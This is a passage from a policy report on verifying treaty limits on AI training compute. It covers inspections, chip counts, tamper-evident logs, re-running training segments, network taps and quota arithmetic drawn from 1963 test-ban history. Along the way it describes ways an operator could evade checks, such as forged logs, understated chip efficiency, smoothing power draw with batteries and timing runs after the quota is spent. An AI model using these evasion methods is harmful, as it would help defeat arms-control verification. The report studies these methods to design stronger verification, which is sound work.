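No photograph can show which model is in the chips' memory or what data a developer is using to train it. The total FLOP of a run is also out of reach, because the capacity of a site sets only an upper limit. A power meter would not solve this, because the energy needed for each operation varies so much that even a perfect meter constrains the total only weakly, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

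Civil and military work can share the same chips. A satellite might show that a data center is inside a military base, which would be a reason for suspicion. But an army can rent chips in a commercial data center, and a model trained for office work may later help analyze intelligence. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because this could make verification much harder.

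### Informants and intercepted messages

People can supply some of what sensors miss. An engineer on a secret project may know which model the team is training, how long the run has lasted and who ordered it. An intercepted message or contract might contain the same facts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement.

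These methods need no new technology, and intelligence agencies can start using them without the other side's permission. Whistleblower programs and interviews work better with an agreement, which could require states to let staff report violations safely and speak to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip production. They suggest tracking these people to check that they have not joined a secret national project.

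Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of the three methods would work. The success of a whistleblower program depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A government could choose a small, trusted team and threaten anyone who talked, or train its staff to lie in interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so human sources would be least likely to help where satellites are also least useful. If no one comes forward, that is only weak evidence that a state is complying.

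A government that obtains good intelligence may be unable to show it to the other party. If it reveals an intercepted message, the other side learns which channel is insecure and stops using it. If it reveals what an informant said, investigators may identify the informant. But if it withholds the details, the accused state can deny the charge, and other countries cannot judge who is right. Baker and colleagues list this difficulty for third parties as a disadvantage of national intelligence. Satellite photographs are easier to share, since commercial companies sell images of the same places.

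One way around the problem is to use secret information to decide where to look for evidence that can be made public. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections, according to Wasil and colleagues. A tip from an informant could guide the choice of site in the same way. Under New START, a team named the base it would inspect only after landing, so a government could act on a tip without disclosing it. For a training run, this would work only if the inspectors could find evidence inside the data center that both sides would accept.

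## What could inspectors establish inside a data center?

Inspectors inside a data center can count the chips instead of estimating their number from satellite images. They can also trace cables, read meters and ask for records. How much they can establish about a finished training run depends mostly on records that the operator began keeping before the run started.

Suppose a state has declared a site with 100,000 H100 chips in 3,125 racks, with four servers to a rack and eight chips to a server. The operator says the whole site spent 132 days of the past year training one model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and the other 233 days on inference. That training run is legal in the reference case, but only 10^26 FLOP below the ceiling. No two states have agreed on inspections of this kind, so the visit described here is hypothetical and combines proposals for AI with ordinary arms control practice.

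### From the floor plan to the serial numbers

The inspectors would need a detailed declaration to compare with the building. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, models such a declaration on the inventories states give the International Atomic Energy Agency, which list all the nuclear material at a facility by type, quantity, form and location. A data center's inventory would list its chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling. Krawec considers such an inventory hard to obtain for now because no international body has the power to demand it. Two states could demand it of each other in a treaty.

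Inspectors first check the floor plan by walking through the halls and looking for rooms, power feeds or cooling pipes that it leaves out. This check supports claim 2, that the site's declared capacity is right, because an undeclared hall could hold thousands of extra chips. It does not establish what is in the racks.

Next, one inspector could count all 3,125 racks in about nine hours, at ten seconds a rack, then open a few to confirm that each holds four servers. This count also supports claim 2 and is far more precise than an outside estimate. A satellite analyst could easily mistake 130,000 chips for 100,000, but an inspector would find more than 900 extra racks. The count does not show which chips the servers contain, and the same number of B200s would have about 2.5 times the computing power.

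Inspectors can test the accuracy of a site's chip inventory by checking serial numbers in both directions. They pick numbers from the inventory and ask to see those chips, which can reveal chips that have left the site. They also pick chips from the racks and look up their numbers, which can reveal chips the operator never declared. If 5 percent of the chips in the racks were missing from the inventory, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The same sample size would work at a site ten times as large. If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips for the same confidence.

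Software could report the serial numbers faster, but the operator controls the software, so inspectors would have to take some servers out and read the labels. Even that would not rule out duplicates, because the manufacturer assigns the numbers. American inspectors looking at Huawei chips would have the same worry about duplicates that they had about Russian missiles.

The serial numbers complete the evidence for claim 2. They also provide a little evidence for claims 1 and 5, which concern undeclared sites and runs elsewhere, because a chip that is in the inventory but missing from its rack has been moved, possibly to an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors also install security cameras, so that declared chips cannot leave unnoticed after the count. They say states could begin such inspections immediately, because the inspections require access but no new technology.

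### Cables, seals and meters

Up to this point, the visit resembles earlier nuclear inspections, which mostly involved simple measurement, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Inspecting the network requires more expertise. Chips in a large data center usually connect to two networks. A very fast back-end network carries gradients and other large blocks of numbers between chips, and a slower front-end network carries prompts, answers and files. Inspectors would trace a sample of the cables and compare them with the declared layout.

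Inspecting the cabling could help check claim 4, that the chips did what the state declared. It would reveal little in the example, because the operator has declared a training run and needs the fast network for it. It would be much more useful at a site declared as inference-only. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing such a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would be enough for text but not for gradients. At ten megabytes a second, sending one gradient for a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day. Inspectors could confirm this arrangement without seeing any code.

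Training methods that exchange updates less often would get around part of the restriction, and the operator could add cables after the inspectors left. Inspectors should also look at the fibers leaving the building, which matter for claim 5 because a site with only slow outside links would be poorly suited to a run spread over several sites.

Seals and meters can provide evidence about the time between visits. A seal across a server cabinet shows whether anyone has opened the cabinet since the last inspection, which supports claims 2 and 4. A sealed power meter can show that the site was nearly idle for two months, which would rule out a large run in that period. If it recorded power quickly enough, it might also detect the rhythmic changes in power use during training, as in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. But on a first visit, inspectors can only install their seals and meters,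 because none are in place yet to check.

A capable state may also know how to defeat a seal. Cankaya therefore treats seals as one layer among several in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously watch the perimeter, the cables of the monitoring equipment, and everyone who entered the building. Inspectors would check the seals and sensors at random intervals. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, similarly proposes tamper-evident cameras that outside parties could access.

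### Comparing the records with the declared run

Finally, the inspectors ask for the records of the run: a log of which chips worked on which job, saved copies of the model, the training code, and a list of the data. They can check whether these agree. For example, training a trillion-parameter model on 150 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^14, or 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which would match a log showing 100,000 H100s running for 132 days at 40 percent of peak speed.

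This is weak evidence for claim 3, that the run stayed under the ceiling, because an operator could write a consistent set of false logs after the run.

A tamper-evident record makes that harder. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and no one has a practical way to reconstruct the file from the hash or to make a different file that matches it. If the operator sends the other state a hash of each day's log, which cryptographers call a commitment, the other state learns nothing about the contents, but the operator can no longer rewrite the log unnoticed. The commitment shows that the log has not changed since the day the hash was made, though the log could have been false from the start.

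Without tamper-evident records, inspectors on a single visit could establish little beyond what was in the building that day. They could not tell whether the declared run lasted 132 days or 200, whether it began with a model that another site had already trained, or whether the chips now used to answer customers' questions were used the same way in spring. If they arrived during a training run, they might detect it with sensors, but they would not know how much computation it had already used.

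### Re-running a sample of the training

A verifier with the right records can repeat part of the training and check whether it produces the claimed result. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the framework that most later proposals build on. In it, developers would save enough information about each training run to prove how they had produced the model. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model held in their memory for inspectors to retrieve, and governments would track the chip supply so that no one could gather a large number of untracked chips.

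In the example, suppose the training run consisted of 500,000 steps, each on a batch of 300 million tokens. A check could go as follows:

1. Every 50 steps, the operator saves the complete state of the training, which gives 10,000 saved stages.
2. The operator immediately sends the verifier a hash of each stage, along with hashes of the code and of the data for the next 50 steps.
3. After the run, the verifier picks a few segments at random. A segment is the 50 steps between two saved stages.
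4. For each segment, the operator loads the starting stage, the code and the data into a machine that the verifier trusts. The machine confirms that they match the hashes.
5. The machine repeats the 50 steps and compares its result with the next saved stage.
6. It reports whether the two agree, and nothing else.

The operator has to commit to every stage before knowing which segments the verifier will choose. Each segment contains 9 × 10^22 FLOP, so a trusted machine with 1,000 H100s could repeat one in about 32 hours. Repeating the whole run would take it 36 years. The operator would also need 100 to 200 petabytes of storage to save 10,000 stages, because the training state of a trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes. The operator could save stages less often, but each segment would then take longer to repeat.

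Random checks work well if much of the record is false. Checking a sample of 30 segments would take about 40 days. The sample would include a false segment 96 percent of the time if the operator had falsified one segment in ten, but only 0.3 percent of the time if the operator had falsified one in 10,000.

One false segment could hide a large violation. Halfway through the record, the operator could swap in a model that had received extra training elsewhere and continue honestly from there, so every later segment would pass. The verifier would therefore also need to compare neighboring stages and repeat any segment in which the model changed unusually fast or far. It should always check the beginning as well, because an operator who started with a trained model would hide all the earlier computation. If the parties agreed in advance on how to generate the random starting parameters, the trusted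 machine could reproduce them exactly.

A run that passed all these tests would strongly support claim 3. It would also support claim 4 for the 132 days of training, but would give no evidence about the rest of the year.

### When an honest re-run does not match

Two computers can run the same training step correctly and get slightly different results. Chips round their results to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. In a large run, the order may depend on which chip finishes first. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so small differences can grow. A verifier who accepts these differences may also give the operator room to make small dishonest changes.

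Engineers can remove the differences by fixing the order of operations. Cankaya cites a system called Verde, which used this method to get identical results from several types of Nvidia GPU. But Verde was running language-model inference in 32-bit arithmetic, which is much slower than the 8-bit arithmetic common in frontier training.

Another approach is to measure the differences and decide whether rounding could explain them. *DiFR* (2025) does this for inference. The operator declares the model, the numerical precision, the settings for choosing each word, and the seed of the random number generator. The verifier then runs the declared model on the same questions and answers and calculates how far its predictions are from the claimed ones. A large difference suggests that the operator used another model, lower precision or other settings. Because the verifier feeds in the claimed answer,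 an early rounding difference does not carry through the rest of the answer. Training has no equivalent way to keep early rounding differences from affecting later results. As far as is publicly known, no one has tested re-running part of a frontier-scale training run as a check between rivals.

The parties also need a plan for mismatches. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not reveal its cause, which might be cheating, a software error, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The checks will not deter anyone if operators can dismiss every failure as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if governments treat every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya recommends extensive testing to learn what normal false alarms look like, and an agreed procedure that requires more disclosure at each stage until the parties identify the cause. The working paper leaves the details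 of that procedure open.

### Work left out of the record

Even a perfect re-run checks only the work the operator declared, and the chips might have done other work that appears in no record. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which the data center keeps a registry of what every chip did and the verifier checks it. The operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

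Compute accounting is most difficult when a declared run is already close to the ceiling. In the example, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours in a year, and the declared training run used 317 million. To push that model over the ceiling, the operator would need another 10^26 FLOP, or about 35 million chip-hours at 40 percent of peak speed. The verifier would therefore have to account for more than 96 percent of the year's chip-hours. A separate secret run at the ceiling would be easier to rule out, since it would need 351 million chip-hours, or 40 percent of the year's total.

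An operator could also hide computation by understating its chips' efficiency. If the chips really ran at 40 percent of peak speed but the operator claimed 30 percent, the declared run would appear to need 176 days instead of 132. The extra 44 days would be enough for 3 × 10^26 FLOP of hidden training. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating the best achievable efficiency of a run as an unsolved research problem. They also discuss how to account for duplicated operations, because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, and an operator could claim that chips were repeating calculations when they were doing something else.

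Shavit proposes that chips save copies of their memory, which inspectors could compare with the saved stages of declared runs. If a copy matched none of them, the chip had been working on something undeclared. The chip's built-in software would have to save these copies reliably, even though the chip belongs to the party under suspicion.

Network taps avoid that dependence. A tap copies the data passing through a cable, and Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators can add taps to existing data centers at several levels of the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes taps on a site's outside connections, designed for data centers with 100,000 chips or more. These taps would send only hashes to the verifier, and the operator would keep the data. Months later, the verifier could choose some of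 the hashes, and a secure facility would check whether the declared model produced the corresponding traffic. If one record in a thousand were false, the verifier would have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one with 3,200 random checks. Repeating that many long training segments would be impractical, but single chatbot answers take far less work to repeat.

These taps would make it difficult to get a secretly trained model, or its answers, out through the network. They would not directly stop the training, and someone could still carry the model out on a disk, so the proposal assumes that guards or cameras watch the building. It defers taps on the back-end network, where chips exchange gradients, to later work. Cankaya's working paper says that monitoring training requires either taps on those much faster links or a monitored perimeter around the whole cluster.

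Inspectors could also erase anything the chips were not supposed to contain. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes a method in which the verifier sends random numbers to a group of machines and asks for them back. The machines can return all the numbers only if they have filled their memory with them, which overwrites whatever was there. The operator then reloads only declared models. The wipe would interrupt a hidden training run and support claim 4 from then on. Cankaya estimates that wiping a few racks would take tens of minutes for their main memory and hours for their solid-state drives. A small amount of memory might escape the wipe.

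### Where would the trusted machine be?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which do not rely on people. One uses security features in the chips, another uses network taps, and the third uses sensors such as power meters. In principle, each complete layer could verify compliance by itself, so the system could still work if one failed. The paper concludes that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Chip features might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, while taps and sensors suit chips already in use.

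In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues base their design on a neutral data center that the parties would build and guard together. Equipment at the operator's site would produce hashes of the computation. The operator would later send the encrypted originals to the neutral center, which would test them and release only the result. The parties could produce the hashes with confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that protects data during a computation and can confirm which code is running. They could also install new networking hardware. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and deploy this hardware in as little as several months of focused work, but they acknowledge uncertainty about its cost and difficulty at scale.

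Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree to trust the same complex chip. A manufacturer can alter a chip in ways nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. The working paper therefore proposes placing three machines inside the inspected site, one from each side and one from a third party. The machines would receive the same data and release a result only if their outputs matched.

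| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main technical evidence | Chip features, network taps or sensors | Confidential computing or new network hardware | Network taps, with optional memory checks |
| Where the re-running happens | Small clusters that both sides can secure | A neutral, jointly guarded data center | Three separate clusters inside the inspected site |
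| Important gap | Methods for catching data and code made to fool a re-run | A neutral center secure against every party | Safe installation, and taps fast enough for training traffic |

Machines in a neutral center would be easier for both parties to inspect, but the operator would have to send its most valuable files there, even if encrypted. Putting the machines inside the inspected site would keep the files on site, but the verifier would have to rely on equipment in a building that the other side controlled.

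None of these systems is ready to verify a treaty. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort.

### The 2026 pilots

Two companies began testing parts of such a system in 2026. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with the *DiFR* method on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It aims to capture the rack's traffic and re-run some of the computation to check whether the results match. The firm is also working on memory wipes and power analysis, and it provided the H200 and current sensor that Kimpson used to test declared workloads. As far as is publicly known, it had not released results from the full pilot by early December.

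The startup Lucid Computing is building a testbed on two servers, each with eight H100s, inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists three claims to test: where the chips are, how the operator is using them, and which model is loaded. A monitoring device inside the cluster compares power and network measurements with a signed description of each job, then issues a tamper-evident receipt. Unlike Amodo's pilot, the initial design does not keep the contents of the traffic, though Lucid plans to add re-running.

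The institute will try to defeat the system, for example by faking power readings or hiding data in network traffic. Lucid cannot review the attack plan beforehand, and the two organizations agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The testbed is valuable because few people have tried to break verification systems as a determined state would. The project is due to last 18 months, and no results appear to be public yet.

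One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent. For the site in the example, a 10 percent error on a full year's work would be about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the gap between the declared run and the ceiling, so inspectors would also need evidence from re-running or another source. Lucid acknowledges that scaling up from 16 chips to 100,000 is unsolved and that its system is not good enough for a treaty. It also cites a progress review by Amodo that found the algorithms well advanced but rated the security of re-running machines, the installation of taps, and physical audits "not on track".

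### Keeping models and customers secret

A data center contains much that its owner will not want a rival's inspectors to see. A copy of a model's parameters would let the rival use the model without paying to train it. The training code may contain methods that competitors do not know, and stored conversations may include customers' medical, legal or military secrets.

Managed access for AI would follow the same principle as New START's counts of covered warheads. During the walk-through, the host could hide customer names and switch off screens but leave the racks and cables visible. Escorts could take any necessary photographs. The inventories could stay confidential, as states' reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency do. When checking records, inspectors would see hashes and the result of each check, but never the model, code or conversations.

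The trusted machine is the difficult part, because it has to process the secrets in readable form. If it leaked one kilobit per second through a hidden channel, leaking a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, but leaking a 3,000-character description of a new training method would take 24 seconds. Slowing the connection therefore protects the model much better than it protects the ideas behind it.

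In Cankaya's design, the operator receives a copy of everything the verifier's equipment sends out and can check that it contains only the agreed answer. The operator's own equipment also retransmits each message at a different time, so that the verifier's machine cannot hide a signal in the timing. The verifier's machine could still leak one bit of information by deliberately giving a different answer from the others, so that no result comes out. The parties would have to agree on how many such failures to tolerate before they investigated.

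## How much could eighteen visits a year prove?

With good records, inspectors could learn a great deal about a single data center, but a quota like New START's would allow only 18 visits a year, and most data centers would go unvisited. Whether 18 is enough depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how much doubt a government will accept. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem in 1963, when they disagreed by four visits a year, which was one of the things that kept them from banning all nuclear tests.

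### Three visits or seven?

Seismographs could pick up most underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article about what arms control can teach AI policy, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

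The American number did at least begin as a calculation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) had never approved fewer than 12 to 20 inspections, a range based on visiting 20 percent of suspicious tremors. But American officials disagreed about how many suspicious tremors there would be:

- The Joint Chiefs cited an Air Force estimate of about 150 a year.
- Defense Secretary Robert McNamara spoke of about 60, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).
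- William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), Foster suggests that intelligence might explain as many as half of these, and that six inspections would be acceptable.

Applied to these estimates, the 20 percent rule gives anything from 30 visits a year to four or five.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote that inspection was generally unnecessary and that the Soviet offer of two or three visits was meant only to help reach an agreement, according to a note published with Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). His number was not based on tremors. The two sides also disagreed about what the Americans had offered. Soviet officials believed that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter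 had been in the room, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of its documents from the period.

They also had not settled what an inspection was. In March, an American delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament repeated Secretary of State Dean Rusk's question, "the number of what?" One American proposal limited each search to 300 to 500 square kilometers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that even 700 square kilometers would include the source of a tremor only two-thirds of the time. They estimated that inspectors would search the wrong ground on more than half of the visits prompted by real explosions.

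McNamara broke the chance of catching a secret test into four probabilities: that seismographs would detect it, that the United States would choose to inspect that tremor, that the search area would include the test site, and that inspectors would find evidence there. *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18* used figures from a Pentagon paper to estimate the overall chance at 1 in 100 with five inspections a year and, under more generous assumptions, 3 in 100 with six. McNamara told President Kennedy the same day that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test.

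Supporters of a small quota assumed the Soviet Union would need a series of tests, each giving inspectors another chance to catch a violation. The Joint Chiefs doubted that inspectors would catch even one test in a series. Smith thought a ban with no inspections, with the United States ready to resume testing, would be better than a poorly inspected ban that made people complacent.

In July, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The treaty signed the following month banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but left underground tests legal.

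### The chance of reaching a violator

Suppose a state has N declared sites, d of them are in violation, and inspectors visit n different sites at random during the year. The chance that they reach at least one violator is:

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of choices that miss every violator. With a single violator, the chance is simply n/N. For 18 visits, the formula gives:

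| Sites in violation | 35 sites | 60 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 30% |
| 2 | 77% | 51% |
| 5 | 98% | 84% |
| 8 | over 99% | 95% |

Russia had about 35 sites under New START. The 60 data centers are only illustrative, because nobody has worked out how many sites the reference case would cover in a given country.

Spreading a violation over several declared sites makes it easier to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calls inspections particularly effective against runs that use many sites, because evidence from one can expose the others. If eight of the 60 declared sites were secretly training one model, 18 random visits would almost certainly reach at least one of them. The visits would have no chance of reaching a run spread over eight undeclared sites with 5,000 H100s each, because inspectors can visit only sites on the list.

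The formula assumes that all sites are equally likely to be in violation and that all 18 visits are interchangeable, although New START reserved eight for weapons that were not deployed. It also assumes that inspectors always recognize a violation when they reach the right site. But if a base had 50 missiles and Russia had lied about one of them, a New START team had a 1 in 50 chance of choosing that missile for the warhead count. Inspectors who sample a data center's racks or records could miss a violation in the same way.

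Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, allows for imperfect inspections. The paper considers how to find nuclear warheads hidden among the 7,852 satellites of the Starlink internet network. If inspectors examine a small fraction f of the satellites and recognize a warhead with probability κ, their chance of finding at least one of D warheads is about:

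1 − (1 − κf)^D

Inspecting a 10 percent sample with 90 percent reliability gives a 37 percent chance of detecting a violation involving five warheads. For one violator among 60 data centers, the same reliability would reduce the chance of detection from 30 to 27 percent.

Huber also points out that if inspectors find nothing in that 10 percent sample, they can be only 43 percent confident that there are no more than five warheads. But a state that has hidden five faces a 37 percent risk of discovery, which may be enough to deter it. A small quota is therefore better at deterring violations than at proving there are none.

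The longer a violation lasts, the more likely inspectors are to visit the site while it is happening. If a data center keeps a hall full of undeclared chips for five years, 18 random visits a year would have an 83 percent chance of reaching the site at least once. This makes a quota reasonably good at checking claim 2, that each site's declared capacity is right.

### A run can end before anyone arrives

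A training run lasts weeks or months. Google's Omaha data center would need an estimated 84 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and a visit on a random date in the year would have a 23 percent chance of falling within those days. If the run left no evidence behind, the chance of catching one violator among 60 sites would therefore drop from 30 percent to about 7 percent. The Stargate data center in Texas could complete such a run in about 16 days if it used all its chips, which would lower the chance to just over 1 percent.

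Even 7 percent is too high, because inspectors who arrived during an illegal run could not tell it from a legal one without records.

Tamper-evident records would bring the chance back to nearly 30 percent. If the records covered the previous 12 months, any visit to the site in the year after the run began could reveal it, even if the run had ended. However, only about 7 of those 30 percentage points come from visits during the run. The other 23 come from visits after the model is finished, and Shavit warns that from then on its owner could copy it without anyone noticing. Records would greatly improve the odds of discovering a violation but do little to help inspectors stop one in progress. Visiting each of the 60 sites at least once every 84 days would take about 261 visits a year.

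How well a given chance of discovery deters a state depends on what the state expects to happen if it is caught. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written at the RAND Corporation, Ikle (1960) argued that a violator may ignore the risk of detection unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. If a state that is caught gets no benefit from the run, a 7 percent risk would deter it only if the penalty were more than 13 times the gain from success. With a 30 percent risk, the penalty would need to be a little over twice the gain, or more than three times if the state could keep the finished model.

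The host can also count the visits. If inspectors had used all 18 by 8 October, the host could begin an 84-day run the next day and finish on 31 December, knowing that no more inspectors would come before the new year.

Mathematicians have studied this problem since the test-ban talks. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how to distribute a fixed number of inspections over a fixed period or a series of events, such as seismic tremors. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended that model to hosts that might violate an agreement more than once. In both models, inspectors catch a violation only if they visit while it is happening.

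Suppose inspectors can visit one site once in a year divided into quarters. If the penalty for being caught is as large as the reward for cheating successfully, then under von Stengel's formula they should visit with a probability of 20 percent in each of the first three quarters and 40 percent in the last. The last quarter gets more weight because a host that has already had its visit can cheat safely for the rest of the year, so inspectors gain by holding the visit back.

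Von Stengel also finds that inspectors gain an advantage if they can commit in advance to a random schedule without revealing the dates. The host then does best to obey the rules as long as any visits remain. The United States and Russia both kept a few visits in reserve in New START's second year.

### Choosing where to look

The calculations so far assume that inspectors choose sites at random. They could instead use satellites, power meters, chip counts and intelligence to decide which sites look suspicious. If this reduced the 60 sites to 20, and the violator was one of the 20, 18 visits would reach it with a probability of 90 percent. The next table combines this with the effect of records:

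| How inspectors choose | Evidence disappears when the run ends | Records cover the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| At random from 60 sites | 7% | 30% |
| At random from 20 suspects, one of them the violator | 21% | 90% |

Each improvement helps much more when combined with the other. Remote monitoring cannot make up for missing records, because inspectors may reach the right building too late.

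The 90 percent figure assumes that the violator is on the list. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the list includes it, the overall chance falls to 45 percent. If the chance that it is on the list is below one third, inspectors would do better to choose from all 60 sites.

The Joint Chiefs raised a related objection in 1963, when some officials wanted to shorten the list of suspicious tremors by considering factors such as geography. They argued that if the United States dismissed tremors in the Arctic because testing there was difficult, the Soviet Union would have a reason to test there. Data center operators could exploit predictable criteria too. If inspectors visited only sites where power use fluctuated as it does during training, an operator could install batteries to smooth out the fluctuations.

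Inspectors can guard against a violator outside the 20 suspected sites by keeping a few visits for the other 40. With 15 visits to the suspects and three to the rest, they would reach a violator among the suspects 75 percent of the time and one among the other sites 7.5 percent of the time. The chance of reaching a violator among the suspects would fall by 15 percentage points, but no declared site would be certain to avoid a visit.

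### A year's visits

Suppose that 20 of the 60 sites are declared as training sites and 40 as inference only. Suppose also that the agreement gives inspectors a right that New START did not, to visit places that have never been on the list. One possible division of the 18 visits is:

| Type of site | Visits | Chance of reaching one violator of this type | Claims tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 declared training sites | 6 | 30% | 2, 3 and part of 4 |
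| 40 sites declared as inference only | 8 | 20% | 2 and 4 |
| Suspected undeclared sites | 4 | Depends on the leads | 1 and 5 |

At the training sites, inspectors would count chips and compare the records with the declared runs. Only these visits would test claim 3, that a declared run stayed under the ceiling. They would also be the slowest, since repeating even a sample of a large run could take more than a month.

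Whether a few long visits are better than many short ones depends on whether each extra hour at a site adds more or less than the hour before. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that inspectors should spread their effort evenly if it adds less, and concentrate on one site chosen at random if it adds more. Counting racks and repeating training segments mostly have diminishing returns, which favors many short visits. But inspectors have to set up and secure the trusted machine before they can repeat any training segments, so a visit can be too short to be useful. The paper also finds that restricting in advance how inspectors divide their effort can be very inefficient. An agreement might therefore do better to cap only the total number of visits than to cap each type separately, as New START did with its ten and eight.

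The inference-only sites get the most visits because there are more of them and because any large training run there would contradict the declaration. Inspectors would check the seals and confirm that the connections between groups of chips were still too slow for training. Remote monitoring would help most at these sites. If readings from meters on the grid connections made ten of the 40 sites look suspicious, inspectors could make six visits to those ten and two to the other 30. They would have a 60 percent chance of visiting a violator among the ten and about a 7 percent chance of visiting one among the rest.

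Only the last four visits test claim 5, that no run took place elsewhere. Random visits to declared sites cannot test it, because inspectors could visit all 60 and find every one in order while a forbidden run was under way in an undeclared building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in checks on how declared chips are used, but notes that under most plausible agreements those chips would include the ones in all of the largest data centers.

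A visit can settle questions about a particular suspected site. If satellite analysts notice an unexplained row of cooling towers beside a small building, inspectors can find out what the towers are cooling. Baker and colleagues recommend combining satellite images and inspections in this way. But if the building turns out to be a cold-storage warehouse, the inspectors have learned almost nothing about the rest of the country. Four visits without a discovery would be weak evidence for claim 5, although the possibility of a visit would make it riskier to build a secret data center where a satellite could see it.

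Reserving four visits for suspected sites lowers the chance of reaching a single violator among the 60 declared sites from 30 percent to 23 percent. That seems worthwhile, because otherwise a state could avoid any risk of inspection at a site by not declaring it. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included on-site inspectors and six included challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects a violation. Overall, though, the proposals concentrated more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones.

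A fixed annual number of visits also fits badly with leads, which may come all at once or not at all. In an April 1963 letter to Khrushchev, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested considering a quota that covered several years, an idea they credited to neutral countries at the Geneva talks (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). A pool of 54 visits over three years would let inspectors make 30 in a year with many leads, but they would then have only 24 for the other two years, and a host that kept count would know how many were left.

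### Permanent monitors

A state can avoid the timing problem by stationing inspectors permanently at a site. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Under it, 30 American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Up to 30 American monitors also worked at Votkinsk under START I, as Thielmann notes in *New START Verification* (2010).

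Permanent monitoring takes far more staff time than short visits. If ten inspectors spend three days at a site, 18 visits require 540 days of work a year. Keeping thirty people at one site all year requires nearly 11,000, about 20 times as many. Thielmann adds that contact between foreign inspectors and military staff makes the host worry about spying, and permanent monitors would have far more time to learn things the agreement did not cover.

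Monitors at a gate would also learn less at a data center than at a missile factory, because they could see new servers arriving but not a finished model leaving through a cable. The closer parallel to Votkinsk would be a factory that makes or packages AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips also need. A few permanent teams at such factories could therefore count a large share of new chips and help check claims 1 and 5. The teams would need the consent of Taiwan and South Korea, where most of these companies are based, and could not account for chips sold before the teams arrived.

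### Challenge inspections

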